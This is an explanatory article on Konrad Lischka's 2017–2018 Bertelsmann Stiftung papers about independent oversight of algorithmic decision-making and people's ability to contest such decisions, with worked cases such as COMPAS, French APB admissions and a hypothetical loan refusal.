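# Konrad Lischka on oversight and contestation of algorithmic decisions

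## Lischka, the foundation project and Germany's position in 2017

Konrad Lischka is a German journalist and writer on digital policy. In the late 2010s he led "Ethics of Algorithms", a project at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation in Gütersloh. The project dealt with software that rates, sorts or selects people, such as programs that estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a defendant will offend again. Lischka and several co-authors argued that independent outsiders must be able to examine such software, that the people it rates must be able to object, and that the public needs to debate the goals built into it. They judged such software by how it affects people's real chance to take part in society, called *Teilhabe* in German.

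Lischka has written about digital society since 1999, according to the author note in the working paper by Krüger and Lischka (2018), *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* ("So That Machines Serve People"). He took a degree in journalism, trained at the Deutsche Journalistenschule, edited the magazine *bücher* and became deputy head of the internet desk at the news site Spiegel Online. He then worked on digital society in the state chancellery of North Rhine-Westphalia, the office of the state's premier, before joining the foundation as a project manager in 2016.

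At the foundation, Lischka belonged to a "Taskforce Digitalisation". In May 2017 he and his colleague Ralph Müller-Eiselt signed the foreword to the project's first paper, Lischka as a project manager in that taskforce. A year later he signed as head of "Ethics of Algorithms". He wrote the first paper, *Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten* ("When Machines Judge People"; Lischka and Klingel, 2017), with Anita Klingel. He wrote another, on algorithms and public discourse, with Christian Stöcker, and the 2018 paper with Julia Krüger, a freelance social scientist in Berlin. He did not write all of the project's early papers. The foundation commissioned Vieth and Wagner (2017), for instance, and the imprint of that paper lists Lischka and Müller-Eiselt as responsible for the publication, not as authors.

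### The software and its setting

Algorithmic decision-making, or ADM, is the use of software to rate, sort or select people. Lischka and his co-authors include both software that acts on the result by itself and software that only advises a human. At the checkout of an online shop, for example, software obtains the customer's credit score, compares it with a threshold, and then shows or hides the option to pay by invoice. No employee looks at the order, and the customer may never learn that a rating took place. In an American courtroom, a judge may see a defendant's risk score and still decide freely what to make of it.

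They use a wider term, ADM process, for the software together with its social setting. In the shop, people decided that the aim was to lose as little money as possible on unpaid bills, chose the data that stand in for reliability, and set the threshold. There may or may not be an employee who takes customers' complaints by phone and has the power to correct the result. All of this is part of the ADM process, and most of it is not visible in the code.

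Krüger and Lischka insist on the wider term because a sound program can be part of a bad process. They ask whether an office has enough staff to deal with errors, whether the staff know what a forecast means, and whether the hierarchy allows employees to overrule it. An audit of the program alone would not answer these questions.

The term also bears on who is responsible. Krüger and Lischka object to the idea that algorithms now rule over people, because it hides the humans who define the problem and the optimisation goal, which is the result the software should maximise. They apply the same argument to programs that learn their own rules from data. Such a program can search personnel files for whatever successful employees have in common, but only after someone has decided what success is and how to measure it. For the same reason, they reject "the AI is autonomous" as an excuse when nobody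 can explain a decision. They attribute the difficulty of explaining such decisions to the combination of partly automated learning and complexity.

### Teilhabe

In the English summary of their 2017 paper, Lischka and Klingel translate *Teilhabe*, literally "having a part", as "participation". There is probably no better single word, but it loses part of the meaning. Krüger and Lischka define *Teilhabe* as an equal say in political decisions plus a fair share in social, cultural and economic development, which includes decent housing, health protection, schooling open to all and access to the labour market. "Participation" conveys the equal say well but the fair share badly, because in English one participates by doing something, whereas a person can lose *Teilhabe* simply because somebody else refuses a loan.

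The German idea also covers material conditions. Krüger and Lischka hold that nobody can take part in social life without a minimum of means, and that the state and the community must enable each person to use the opportunities they formally have. A formal right to apply for a job is therefore not enough if a personality test screens out the same applicant at every employer in town.

Software could still make some decisions fairer. Both papers cite a German study of the apprenticeship market, in which a candidate with a German name had to write five applications on average to get an interview and a candidate with a Turkish name had to write seven. A program that ignores names could narrow that gap, but one that learns from a firm's past hiring could just as easily preserve it. Krüger and Lischka warn of this with software that looks for applicants who resemble the most successful fifth of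 the current workforce.

Drawing on Vieth and Wagner, Krüger and Lischka also want scrutiny of a system to increase with its possible effect on *Teilhabe*. A credit score therefore needs more scrutiny than a spelling checker, because it can keep someone from getting a flat. They ask whether a system rates people at all, how much economic and political power its operator has, how much the people it rates depend on the result, and how many people it reaches. The criterion does not yield a number. What counts as a "fair share" is a political question, and two people who both accept the criterion can disagree about a given system. Krüger and Lischka seem comfortable with that. They deny that anyone can fix the right goals for all systems, which is a large part of why they want public debate about each new one.

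### What Germany used

Germany used little algorithmic decision-making in 2017 compared with the United States. Lischka and Klingel report that courts in nine American states were given risk forecasts in criminal cases, and that software rated up to 70 percent of job applicants in Britain and the United States before a human saw their applications. No German court used such forecasts. In a 2016 survey, 6.0 percent of the 1,000 largest German companies used computerised selection of applicants. Border control at seven German airports used face recognition through a system called EasyPASS.

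The 6 percent of large companies using automated selection is a poor guide to how many applicants had already encountered it. In the same survey, four in ten job seekers said they had done so at least once. Lischka and Klingel report both results without reconciling them. They need not conflict, since one is a share of large employers and the other a share of job seekers, who may send out dozens of applications, some to smaller or foreign firms. Some respondents may also have mistaken an ordinary online form for a selection program. Almost half of the companies (47.5 percent) expected the use of such software to grow. One German supplier, Precire in Aachen, was already inferring personality traits from 15-minute speech samples, and employers used the results to decide whom to interview.

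The police were further along. Lischka and Klingel count 14 German pilot projects and tests of software that forecasts where crimes will happen, either running or in development. The best-known German product, Precobs, divides a city into squares of 250 by 250 metres and marks those where another burglary is likely soon after a first one. It carries less risk than a list of suspects because it rates places and uses no data about offenders or victims. However, it still steers patrols towards some neighbourhoods.

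Face recognition was about to spread beyond airports. In 2016 the interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, called for it at all German railway stations and airports, and in February 2017 the railway company Deutsche Bahn announced a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station. Krüger and Lischka later used this trial for a simple calculation. If 160,000 people pass through a station in a day and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of them as wanted (an assumed rate, not one measured at Südkreuz), it produces 1,600 false alarms, each of which could lead police to stop an innocent person. The operator can make the software more cautious, but then it will miss more of the people the police are looking for, and technical improvements cannot settle which error is preferable.

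Lischka and Klingel saw Germany's delay as an opportunity to learn from American mistakes and settle the rules before ADM systems spread. They wanted the debate to cover whether to use ADM in some fields at all, as well as how. They wrote that where a society has chosen to share risks, ADM must not shift those risks back to individuals. This principle would protect arrangements such as Germany's statutory health insurance, in which contributions depend on income, not illness.

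### The Schufa ruling

The picture of Germany as a latecomer was least accurate in credit. German lenders had long relied on scores from Schufa, the country's best-known credit agency, and a dispute about those scores had already reached the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

As Lischka and Klingel recount it, a woman failed to get a loan after Schufa had scored her. Schufa sent her an overview of her data, but she thought the law required more and sued to learn how it had assessed her. In 2014 the court ruled that Schufa did not have to disclose how it calculated scores, because the formula was a trade secret. The secret also covered the statistical values used in the formula, the weight of each element and the groups with which Schufa compared her. When the 2017 paper appeared, her complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court was still pending.

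Under the ruling, people in her position could see their stored data and point out, for example, that a debt on file was not theirs. But they could not see the weights or the comparison group, so they had no means of showing that the agency had drawn the wrong conclusion from correct data. German law did set a standard for that conclusion. Under the data protection act of the time, the data behind a score had to be demonstrably relevant to the forecast, by a scientifically recognised statistical method, and an agency could not rely on addresses alone. The woman, however, could not check for herself whether Schufa met that standard. She would have had to trust the agency or a third party with access to the formula.

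No one in Germany had forced the state to open its own algorithmic systems to scrutiny either. Lischka and Klingel found no German counterpart to the French pupils' organisation that went to court to obtain the code used in university admissions.

### Voices before the project

Others had started the German debate before the foundation joined it. The group AlgorithmWatch went public on 4 May 2016 and introduced four founders in its launch slides (AlgorithmWatch, 2016): the legal philosopher Lorena Jaume-Palasí, the data journalist Lorenz Matzat, the journalist Matthias Spielkamp and the computer scientist Katharina Zweig of the Technical University of Kaiserslautern.

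In their one-page programme, AlgorithmWatch's *The ADM Manifesto*, the founders wrote that most ADM is a black box to the people it affects, and that this is not inevitable and must end. They held that ADM is never neutral and that its creators, who include more people than the designer, are responsible for its results. They also argued that ADM must be intelligible so that it can be subject to democratic control, and that democratic societies have a duty to make it so through technology, regulation and oversight institutions. Their last thesis, which Lischka and Klingel quote in their foreword, is that people must decide how much of their freedom they are willing to give up to ADM.

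AlgorithmWatch's manifesto defines ADM differently from Lischka's papers, and the difference matters for the law. The manifesto describes a chain of steps from the design of the data collection through analysis and interpretation to an automatic action. Read strictly, that excludes a judge who reads a risk score and then decides. Lischka's definition includes the judge, along with every official or clerk who formally makes the final decision but in practice follows the system's output.

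The manifesto also did not specify who should examine what. Zweig had a more practical proposal, part of which she had made before the launch. In a speech on 10 March 2016, *Informationsfreiheit vs. Filter Bubble* (Zweig 2016), she explained why the use of algorithms needs an ethics, and her slides called for an "Algorithmen-TÜV". The TÜV organisations carry out regular safety tests on cars in Germany. Her version would test algorithms for their effects and side effects on society. It would not publish the algorithms, because Zweig thought that disclosure would achieve little and that companies could not bear the commercial cost.

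On 22 November 2016, Zweig presented the idea of an inspectorate for algorithms at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, in a lunchtime talk titled *Algorithmen und Teilhabe* ("Algorithms and Participation") (Zweig 2016). She added a proposal for a package leaflet, like those that come with medicine. It would state what problem the algorithm "cures", where it is meant to be used, what assumptions its model rests on, and what side effects it has. The inspectorate would be independent and non-profit, and would award a seal. It would cover as few algorithms as possible, since Zweig considered most of them harmless.

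The leaflet and the inspectorate depend on each other. A drug company can list side effects because somebody ran trials, but an operator that has never studied the people its software rejected would not know what to list. Even a good leaflet would not have given the Schufa plaintiff what she sued for, because it describes a product in general and she wanted to know about her own score. An inspector with access to the formula could at least have told her whether the method was sound, without making the trade secret public.

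The talk anticipated much of what the foundation later published. Zweig pointed out that people whom an algorithm has excluded from a loan, a job or a university place can no longer prove it wrong, and that the rich and well connected will be subject to such ratings less often than everyone else. She also saw gains in *Teilhabe*, for example from software that shows immigrant pupils a term in their first language. Lischka and Klingel credit her for the term ADM, and in 2018 the foundation published a paper of hers on sources of error. Lischka's own contribution was mainly to tie these ideas to documented cases and then to a list of things governments, companies and civic groups could do.

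He and his co-authors presented the results as working papers. Lischka and Klingel call theirs a first interim stage and released it under a free licence for others to use in workshops and build on. Krüger and Lischka did the same and asked for criticism. On its project page, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Ethics of Algorithms* team gives the aim as the design of algorithmic systems that lead to more participation for all. This is advocacy, and Lischka and his co-authors did not test any systems themselves. The first paper gathered nine cases, most of them American, and whatever evaluations others had done.

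## 2017: the case for review by independent outsiders

Lischka and Klingel drew one requirement from each of their nine cases. They admit the division is somewhat artificial, because a badly run process tends to have several faults at once. Their figures date from early 2017 or before, and some of the systems have since changed or closed.

| Case in the 2017 paper | Requirement | Since then |
|---|---|---|
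| Reoffending scores in US courts (COMPAS) | The process must be able to reveal all kinds of wrong predictions | Still in use; the maker now trades as Equivant |
| Chicago police list of people likely to shoot or be shot | Staff must use forecasts for their intended purpose | Police gave up the list in 2019 |
| Forecasts of lead poisoning in Chicago | The means must fit the social goal | The developers published a validation study in 2020 |
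| Poverty maps from satellite photographs | Social concepts need sound, publicly debated measures | Togo used a related method to direct cash aid in 2020 |
| FBI face recognition | Evaluation must cover the whole system and its consequences | Still in use |
| Online personality tests for US job applicants | Several different processes must exist side by side | Still in use |
| French university admission (APB) | Independent outsiders must be able to check the process | Parcoursup replaced it in 2018 |
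| Burglary forecasts by location | Evaluation must include side effects, such as crime moving elsewhere | PredPol, a leading US supplier, closed in 2023 |
| US credit scores | Nobody should use a score for unrelated purposes | Still in use, also by insurers |

### Risk scores in American courts

COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Its maker, then called Northpointe, based it on 137 questions. Some answers come from police files and others from a form the defendant fills in. The form includes questions about how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. Northpointe did not publish how it weighted each answer.

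Judges see a number from 1 to 10. An 8 means that the defendant's raw score falls into the eighth tenth from the bottom of a comparison group of 7,381 offenders whom US prisons assessed in 2004 and 2005, but it is easy to misread as an 80 percent chance of a new offence. Some judges have relied openly on the number. Lischka and Klingel describe the case of Eric Loomis, whom police in Wisconsin arrested in 2013 in a car used in a shooting. Loomis admitted evading the officers. The judge sentenced him to eight and a half years, explaining that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community.

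In 2016 ProPublica, an American newsroom financed by foundations, checked the COMPAS scores of about 7,000 people whom police in Broward County, Florida, had arrested in 2013 and 2014 against whether they faced new charges within two years. Of those marked as likely to commit a violent crime, 20 percent faced a charge for one. Of those marked as likely to commit any offence, 61 percent came to the attention of the police again, counting minor offences. Lischka and Klingel call 61 percent slightly better than chance, but this comparison is loose because they do not give the reoffending rate for the whole group, which is how often random guesses would be right.

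The public dispute began with the finding that black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were twice as likely as white ones to have had a high score. The researchers Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp replied that this did not make COMPAS biased. They argued that the difference in errors reflected the defendants and the justice system rather than a fault in the assessment, because a larger share of black defendants reoffended.

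Both sides could accept the same figures because they meant different things by fairness. ProPublica asked whether people who did not reoffend were equally likely to be wrongly labelled in both groups. The defence fits another standard, under which a given score should be right equally often in both groups. To see how the two standards conflict, suppose a score flags people as dangerous in two groups of 1,000. In each group, it flags 60 percent of those who later reoffend, and 60 percent of its flags are right.

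| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Right flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a flag | 40% | 17% |

Six in ten flags are correct in both groups, so the score passes the second test. It fails ProPublica's test because a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

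The gap is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, c the share of reoffenders whom the score catches, and r the share of its flags that are right. The share of non-reoffenders with a flag is then

p / (1 − p) × c × (1 − r) / r

When c and r are the same for both groups, only p differs, and the group with more reoffenders has the higher rate of false flags. The gap closes if both groups reoffend at the same rate or if every flag is correct. An operator could require a false-flag rate of 17 percent for both groups, but that would allow only 86 false flags in group A. If six in ten flags still had to be correct, group A would have 129 correct flags, and the score would flag 26 percent of its reoffenders, compared with 60 percent of group B's.

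Somebody therefore has to choose, and Lischka and Klingel did not want to leave the choice to programmers. They argued that it raises basic questions of justice and needs public debate before courts use the software. In the United States, that debate began only after courts had used such scores for years, and until then a few designers' preference had passed for an objective result. The arithmetic also takes the reoffending rates as given, although new charges depend partly on where the police look. Lischka and Klingel raised a similar problem with another American risk tool, which takes into account when a person first had contact with the police. This counts against anyone who grew up in a poor, heavily policed neighbourhood.

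### Errors that nobody sees

They require COMPAS's predictions to be falsifiable, meaning that it must be possible to discover that a given prediction about a person was wrong. In court, one kind of error is far easier to discover than the other. If someone has a low score and the judge grants probation, a new offence exposes the mistake. If someone has a high score by mistake and the judge orders prison, nobody learns that this person would have stayed out of trouble, and the prisoner has no way to prove it.

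Lischka and Klingel call this asymmetric learning and expect it to get worse. A longer stay in prison can itself make a new offence more likely, for instance because the prisoner meets other criminals. The high score then looks correct. If developers retrain the software on such cases, they build the error into the next version.

Lischka and Klingel suggest a remedy that doesn't involve changing the code. If a high score led to probation with intensive supervision, more of the wrongly rated people could show that the score was mistaken. ProPublica's work supports this indirectly, since its reporters could count wrong high scores only because many people with high scores were at liberty during those two years. A 2013 review that Lischka and Klingel cite found that most American risk tools had been validated in only one or two studies, often by the tool's own developers. Nearly all the studies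 tested whether known reoffenders had received higher scores, and did not measure how many people with high scores went on to reoffend, which is what a defendant would want to know.

### University places in France

From 2009 the French education ministry used a system called Admission Post-Bac (APB) to assign school leavers to courses in higher education. In 2015 it handled about 740,000 pupils and more than 11,000 courses. Each pupil ranked up to 24 courses. Where a course had too many applicants, APB gave priority first to those who had finished school in the same district, then to those who had ranked the course higher, and drew lots as a last resort. About 60 percent of pupils got their first choice.

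These rules became public only after a long legal dispute. In January 2016 Droits des lycéens, which represents pupils, asked for the source code. The ministry deliberately waited until that year's deadlines had passed, so as "not to worry" the applicants. In June it released a diagram that outsiders could not verify, and argued that the code ran to more than 250 incomprehensible pages and that publishing it would invite hackers. After several lawsuits the ministry handed over the code in October 2016, by post, on paper and without any explanation of the variables. Droits des lycéens put the documents on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and asked volunteers to help understand them.

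The rule about districts gave pupils around Paris a large advantage, because many of the most sought-after universities are there. Leïla Frouillou, a researcher at the Sorbonne, found that pupils from the districts of Créteil and Versailles had a much better chance of a place at one of these universities than pupils from Marseille or Lyon, whatever their qualifications. Lischka and Klingel infer that APB was indirectly selecting by wealth, since housing near Paris is expensive. That inference goes a little far, because the Créteil district includes some of the poorest suburbs in France, so an address there is at best a rough guide to a family's income. The regional advantage is clear, but they could not tell whether the ministry had overlooked it or accepted it for other reasons. Secrecy would have made an oversight harder for others to notice, and they thought the ministry should have defended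 a deliberate choice in public before introducing the system.

The ministry could have made a better case for secrecy than the one about hackers, because people adapted to the rules once they knew them. Some parents moved into a favourable district shortly before their child's final exams. Pupils ranked crowded courses highest even if they cared little about them, because an offer from a less crowded course would have cancelled every choice ranked below it. This added applicants to the crowded courses and worsened the lottery odds for pupils who really wanted them.

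Lischka and Klingel accept that full transparency can lead to gaming, but reply that an operator can open a process to explanation and independent evaluation without publishing every detail. They are less persuaded by the hacking argument, because a ministry can repair the weaknesses that outsiders find, and the finance ministry had already put some of its own tax software on GitHub. Their reply about gaming works if there is an evaluator whom the public trusts and who can get more than a diagram from the operator. France had no such evaluator for APB, and the pupils had to go to court for the whole code.

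### One test for a whole job market

Kyle Behm, an American engineering student, had returned to university after successful treatment for bipolar disorder and wanted a part-time job. He had worked in supermarkets before, but seven employers, including fast-food outlets, building-supply stores and supermarkets, turned him down for minimum-wage jobs after similar online personality tests. The tests asked applicants how far they agreed with statements on topics such as frequent mood changes.

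A candidate whom one manager dislikes may still be hired by another. Lischka and Klingel point out that this variety of judgment disappears when many employers buy their tests from a few suppliers. One supplier spoke of rejecting 30 percent of applicants automatically. If seven employers used seven unrelated tests that each rejected 30 percent, about one applicant in 4,600 would fail all of them. If all seven used the same test with the same cut-off, three in ten would. Real tests overlap to some degree, so the true figure lies in between, but the calculation shows why Lischka and Klingel wanted different processes to exist side by side.

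The suppliers have little reason to look for people like Behm. If he became a branch manager at another chain within two years, none of the seven employers would go back and ask why the test had been wrong. When a low-paid job attracts plenty of applicants, a wrongful rejection costs the employer almost nothing. The test doesn't have to find the best people, as long as it is cheaper than the old way of choosing. Xerox Services, which ran call centres, did drop one criterion, the length of an applicant's commute, because it could disadvantage people from poorer, mainly black neighbourhoods. Its head of personnel said of the selection software, "I don't know why this works".

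Lawsuits did not correct much either. Applicants seldom know enough about a test to find grounds for a complaint, and people looking for minimum-wage work can rarely afford a lawyer. Most will sensibly put their effort into the next application. Behm's father contacted the companies, and most offered his son a suitable job if he agreed not to sue. Such a deal would have left the test unchanged for everyone else. Behm complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, which was still investigating when the paper appeared.

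Credit reports offer a more hopeful comparison, because Americans can see the data in them and dispute it. In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, 1,001 participants checked their reports. Of all participants, 26 percent found errors and 21 percent obtained a correction, so most of those who found errors got them corrected. The score itself changed for 13 percent. Objections evidently work when people can see what they are objecting to. But like the plaintiff in the 2014 Schufa case, the participants could not challenge the formula. A mistake could also affect them outside banking. In 2012, 47 percent of personnel departments in an American survey checked the credit of some or all applicants. A below-average score could also add as much as 1,301 dollars a year to a car insurance premium, however well the person drove.

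Lischka applied the same reasoning to the ranking of news, in a talk in Fulda in March 2017 and in joint work with Christian Stöcker, a professor at the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences. In *Wie algorithmische Prozesse Öffentlichkeit strukturieren*, Stöcker and Lischka explain that search engines and social networks rank items by measurements such as how long people look at something and how fast they scroll, which are not the criteria a journalist would use. Such measurements are easy to misinterpret. Lischka and Stöcker (2017), in *Digitale Öffentlichkeit*, give the example of Facebook's "super hiders", the 5 percent of users who accounted for 85 percent of all hidden posts. These users were not dissatisfied, although hiding a post looks like a sign of displeasure. The selection is also centralised, much as with the personality tests. Lischka (2017), in *Wie algorithmisch sortierte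 Intermediäre wirken*, told a Munich audience that anyone can still publish, but that publishing no longer brings reach. At the re:publica conference in May 2017, Lischka and Stöcker (2017), in *Etwas Empirie*, reported that 57 percent of people online used such services on a given day to follow current affairs, but only 6 percent named social media as their main source of news, against 51 percent for television. They called the services relevant to how people form opinions, but not decisive.

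### Good forecasts and too few inspectors

Lischka and Klingel did not assume that people judge better than software. They cite an Israeli study of 1,112 parole rulings in which prisoners did better early in the day and after meal breaks, a result that other researchers dispute. Software applies the same rule at any hour. It can process far more data than a person, and once developers have built it, each additional case costs almost nothing. In Virginia, which introduced risk scores in 2002, the number of prisoners had grown by 5 percent since 2005, compared with 31 percent in the decade before. Other changes may have contributed, but the slower growth is compatible with judges using low scores to keep people out of prison.

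The satellite case is their most favourable one. Researchers at Stanford University trained software to estimate poverty in African villages from daytime satellite photographs. In Rwanda, its estimates of household wealth correlated at 0.75 with survey results, compared with 0.62 for a method based on mobile phone data. The researchers could use existing measures of poverty, spending per head and household wealth, which development agencies had discussed and applied for years. Experts had therefore already publicly done most of the operationalisation, which means turning a social idea into something a machine can measure.

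Lischka and Klingel use lead poisoning in Chicago to show that accurate forecasts can leave the main problem unsolved. Almost 90 percent of the city's housing dates from before 1978, when the United States banned lead paint. In 2013, one in ten children under six had more lead in their blood than the official limit, a rate four times the national average. The city could order a landlord to renovate only after a child had fallen ill, and no political majority supported spending public money on preventive renovation.

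The city and the University of Chicago therefore developed software to identify the most dangerous buildings and the children most at risk. The researchers had 2.5 million blood tests from about a million children and the results of 120,000 house inspections, all from 1993 to 2013. They trained several models on data from part of that period and tested how well the models predicted the results for the rest. With a good ranking, inspectors could visit the most dangerous houses first, before a child showed symptoms.

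In 2015, however, Chicago had eleven inspectors and three nurses for this work, barely a quarter of its 2010 staff. Lischka and Klingel suspected that any gain in efficiency would at best make up for the cuts. They would probably agree that a ranking matters most when inspectors are scarce, since they call the software an improvement on spreading too little money too widely. But they complained that people discussed the software without discussing the budget. If a city starts from the children's health instead of the software, it has to ask how many inspectors it needs and whether to remove the paint before anyone is ill, as well as which houses to inspect first.

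This is the practical meaning of a rule in the foreword to Lischka and Klingel's *When Machines Judge People* (2017). In the English edition's wording, what is "socially meaningful", rather than "technically possible", should guide the use of ADM. The rule requires a city to settle the goal and the means first, and to judge the software by what it contributes to them. It does not determine how much the city should spend on lead paint.

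### Who did the checking

Much of the evidence came from outsiders who had spent time and money getting it. ProPublica analysed thousands of scores, and the French pupils went to court. In the face-recognition case, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found that the FBI had tested how often a list of 50 suggestions included the right person (86 percent of the time, if that person was in the database). The FBI had not tested the shorter lists that its system also produced, although the default was 20 names. It also had not measured how often the system suggested innocent people, on the grounds that the lists were only suggestions.

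In Chicago, the research organisation RAND examined the police list of people likely to shoot someone or be shot. The police had said the list was meant to prevent violence through home visits and offers of help. RAND found no effect on gun violence in the first year, and only three of 405 murder victims had been on the list. People on it were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because officers used the list to look for suspects.

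Lischka and Klingel wrote that their analysis was possible only because independent third parties could test the quality of the decisions, which is too strong for some of their own cases. They found no independent evaluation of the hiring tests and had to rely on press reports, a book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil and what the companies chose to disclose. But the lack of an evaluation supports their larger point, because the hiring tests affected far more people than APB did and the public knew far less about them. A society could debate a system only if a newsroom, audit office or pupils' organisation happened to take an interest and could afford to pursue it, and Lischka and Klingel concluded that this had to change.

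## 2018: proposals for oversight and for contesting decisions

In May 2018 Krüger and Lischka collected what governments, companies, developers and civic groups could do about faults like those in the 2017 cases. Many of the ideas came from other people, often American lawyers and computer scientists. Krüger and Lischka sorted them, noted for each one who would have to act, and added recommendations of their own. Krüger and Lischka (2018), in *Machines in the Service of Humankind*, the English edition of that November, divide the work into four fields:

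- **Goals:** does a system pursue something that makes sense for society?
- **Implementation:** does it achieve this in practice, and can anyone check?
- **Diversity:** are there enough different systems and operators?
- **Conditions:** do the state and its citizens know enough to shape and challenge such systems?

Krüger and Lischka base their case for diversity on the hiring tests, where one supplier's mistake could affect an applicant at one employer after another. To make room for more suppliers, they want wider access to data sets, including those from publicly funded research. They also want public buyers to require that systems be open to audit. For the fourth field, they recommend a survey of what people know about algorithms, and teaching software such as Justice.exe, a program by students at the University of Utah. The user sentences 50 invented defendants, and the program then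 shows which traits, such as a criminal record or skin colour, it has learned to associate with the user's harshest sentences.

In an article of 14 May 2018, now on the website reframe[Tech], Lischka and Krüger promised many "very concrete" ideas. But in the paper itself, they label most of the proposals as ideas or early prototypes and concede that many still lack detail and a clear division of tasks.

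### School places in New York

New York City used software to assign pupils to secondary schools based on the pupils' preferences, the schools' admission criteria and the number of places. Krüger and Lischka report that the number of pupils without a school fell from 31,000 to 3,000 in the software's first year. The city's Independent Budget Office later praised the system for placing far more pupils at schools they wanted than the old procedure had.

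The same office doubted that satisfying preferences was the best goal. Pupils with below-average marks mostly went to schools with below-average ratings. They or their parents had asked for these schools, so the system was working as intended. But weaker schools and pupils with low marks are concentrated in the poorer districts, families consider distance when choosing schools, and some schools select mainly by distance. A system that satisfies everyone's preferences as well as it can will therefore reproduce the differences between districts.

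An auditor who compared the software with its specification might have found nothing to correct. The city could instead have tried to separate children's chances from their background, for example by reserving places at popular schools for pupils from poorer districts. Some other families would then have been given a school they had ranked lower. Krüger and Lischka call both goals defensible, and testing the software cannot show which one to choose. They want the city to choose the goal politically, involving as many citizens as possible, especially those the system will affect.

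They also point out that software of this kind distributes a fixed number of school places. Before a programmer starts work, someone has already decided to improve the distribution rather than improve the schools or open more of them. Chicago had made a similar choice when it ranked houses for its few inspectors who check for lead.

Consultation would make such choices public, but it would not remove the conflict. Krüger and Lischka do not say how to decide when the people consulted still disagree, how to involve a very large public, or who would explain the technical details. The parents with the most time and education might also dominate the consultation, and they may well be the ones the existing rule suits.

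### Before a system goes into use

Krüger and Lischka suggest a "matrix of interests", in which developers write down a system's possible goals and whom each one serves. Software that allocates hospital beds, for instance, could be designed to keep wards full, bring in high payments from insurers, provide good care or protect the hospital's reputation. The matrix would also show developers whom they still need to consult. Krüger and Lischka describe several models for this consultation, including review boards with public members, which the American legal scholar Danielle Citron had proposed, and patients' representatives in medical organisations.

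The matrix could feed into an impact assessment, which documents a system's goals, data and expected effects and is modelled on the environmental studies done before large building projects. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wanted to require operators to write one and have an independent body review it. Krüger and Lischka see Zweig's package leaflet as a similar idea. They would add side effects on individuals, the expected error rate and checks during operation, such as comparing incoming data with the training data. They also report the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's proposal that police forces compare several crime-forecasting programs for effectiveness and discrimination.

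In New York, an assessment of this kind could have included a forecast of which pupils would go to which schools. Critics could then have challenged the goal before the first placements. But somebody would have had to ask how pupils would be distributed among the schools, because a forecast that counted only fulfilled preferences would have looked excellent.

The two versions of the argument differ on whether assessments should be compulsory. The paper's options range from a voluntary commitment to a legal duty with penalties. In a shorter book chapter, *Was zu tun ist, damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*, Krüger and Lischka put the word "mandatory" in the heading. The stricter version seems better, since an operator that expects an embarrassing result has the least reason to volunteer.

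Professional ethics is a weaker instrument, and Krüger and Lischka acknowledge the difficulties. Doctors share a training path and professional bodies that can enforce a code, but the people who build an ADM system may be statisticians, product managers or data scientists, many of whom trained in other fields. They also often have no control over how a customer uses the result. A code that tried to define good outcomes for every use would be too vague to help.

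They therefore prefer a code about procedure that obliges developers to make public scrutiny possible. They start from five principles from FAT/ML, a network of researchers concerned with fairness in machine learning. Developers should provide a visible channel for complaints, explain decisions in plain language, record sources of error, let outsiders test the system and check for unfair differences between groups. They point to the German Press Council as an example of how to apply a code to new cases, since it has a committee for reviewing individual cases and a fixed procedure for updating its code.

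### A refused loan

Many people will have had no part in any of this and will encounter the system only when it makes a decision about them. An invented case illustrates the steps Krüger and Lischka describe in the chapter. A bank's software refuses a loan to a woman who earns 28,000 euros a year.

To contest a decision, a person first has to learn that software rated her, which an ordinary letter of refusal need not mention. Krüger and Lischka favour a "data letter", an idea from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Companies and public bodies would regularly send people the data held on them, including conclusions drawn from it, such as the customer class a company has assigned them.

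Next she needs to know the basis of the rating. Say the bank calculates

points = income in thousands of euros + 2 × years in current job − 8 × unpaid bills on file

and lends to anyone with at least 30 points. She has been in her job for three years and has one unpaid bill on file, so she gets 28 + 6 − 8 = 26.

The bank may want to keep this formula secret, and if the program were more complex, even the bank's own staff might be unable to explain the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, whose work Krüger and Lischka discuss at length, proposed counterfactual explanations for such cases. Such an explanation gives the smallest change in the input that would have altered the result. The bank could tell her that she would have received the loan with an income of 32,000 euros.

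That is useful if she expects a pay rise. But two more years in the job would also have been enough, and so would removing the unpaid bill. Which change is "smallest" depends on how one compares euros with years and bills. Krüger and Lischka report that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell expect the most helpful explanation to describe the change most within reach for the person concerned. A bank would need to know something about her life to choose that change, or it could list several.

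The choice matters because the sentence about income can be correct even when the decision is wrong. Suppose the unpaid bill belongs to someone else with the same name. Without it she has 34 points and already qualifies, but an explanation that mentions only her income gives her no reason to look for the mistake, so she also needs to see the data.

Even when the data is correct, the explanation does not test the formula. It does not show whether years in a job are a sound measure of reliability, whether the bank had enough data on people like her, or how the software treats other applicants. Krüger and Lischka list bad data, under-represented groups and a faulty decision structure among the errors that such explanations may miss. They add that the program that produces the explanations could be secret or unreliable. They still consider the idea promising, but want more work on it before anyone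 relies on it.

The third step is to let people object. When a decision has serious or legal consequences, Krüger and Lischka want people to be able to have a human review it, give their side and appeal. They also want operators to document their data and methods, because reviewing a decision requires reconstructing how it was made.

The last step is correction. If the bill is not hers, an employee can delete it, recalculate and grant the loan. If she objects to the two points for each year in a job, the employee can at most make an exception for her. An individual complaint procedure is poorly suited to changing the formula, because that would affect every applicant.

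### Individuals and groups in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, the same month the German paper appeared. The regulation lets people obtain a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. For certain automated decisions, they can also demand human intervention and meaningful information about the logic and intended effects.

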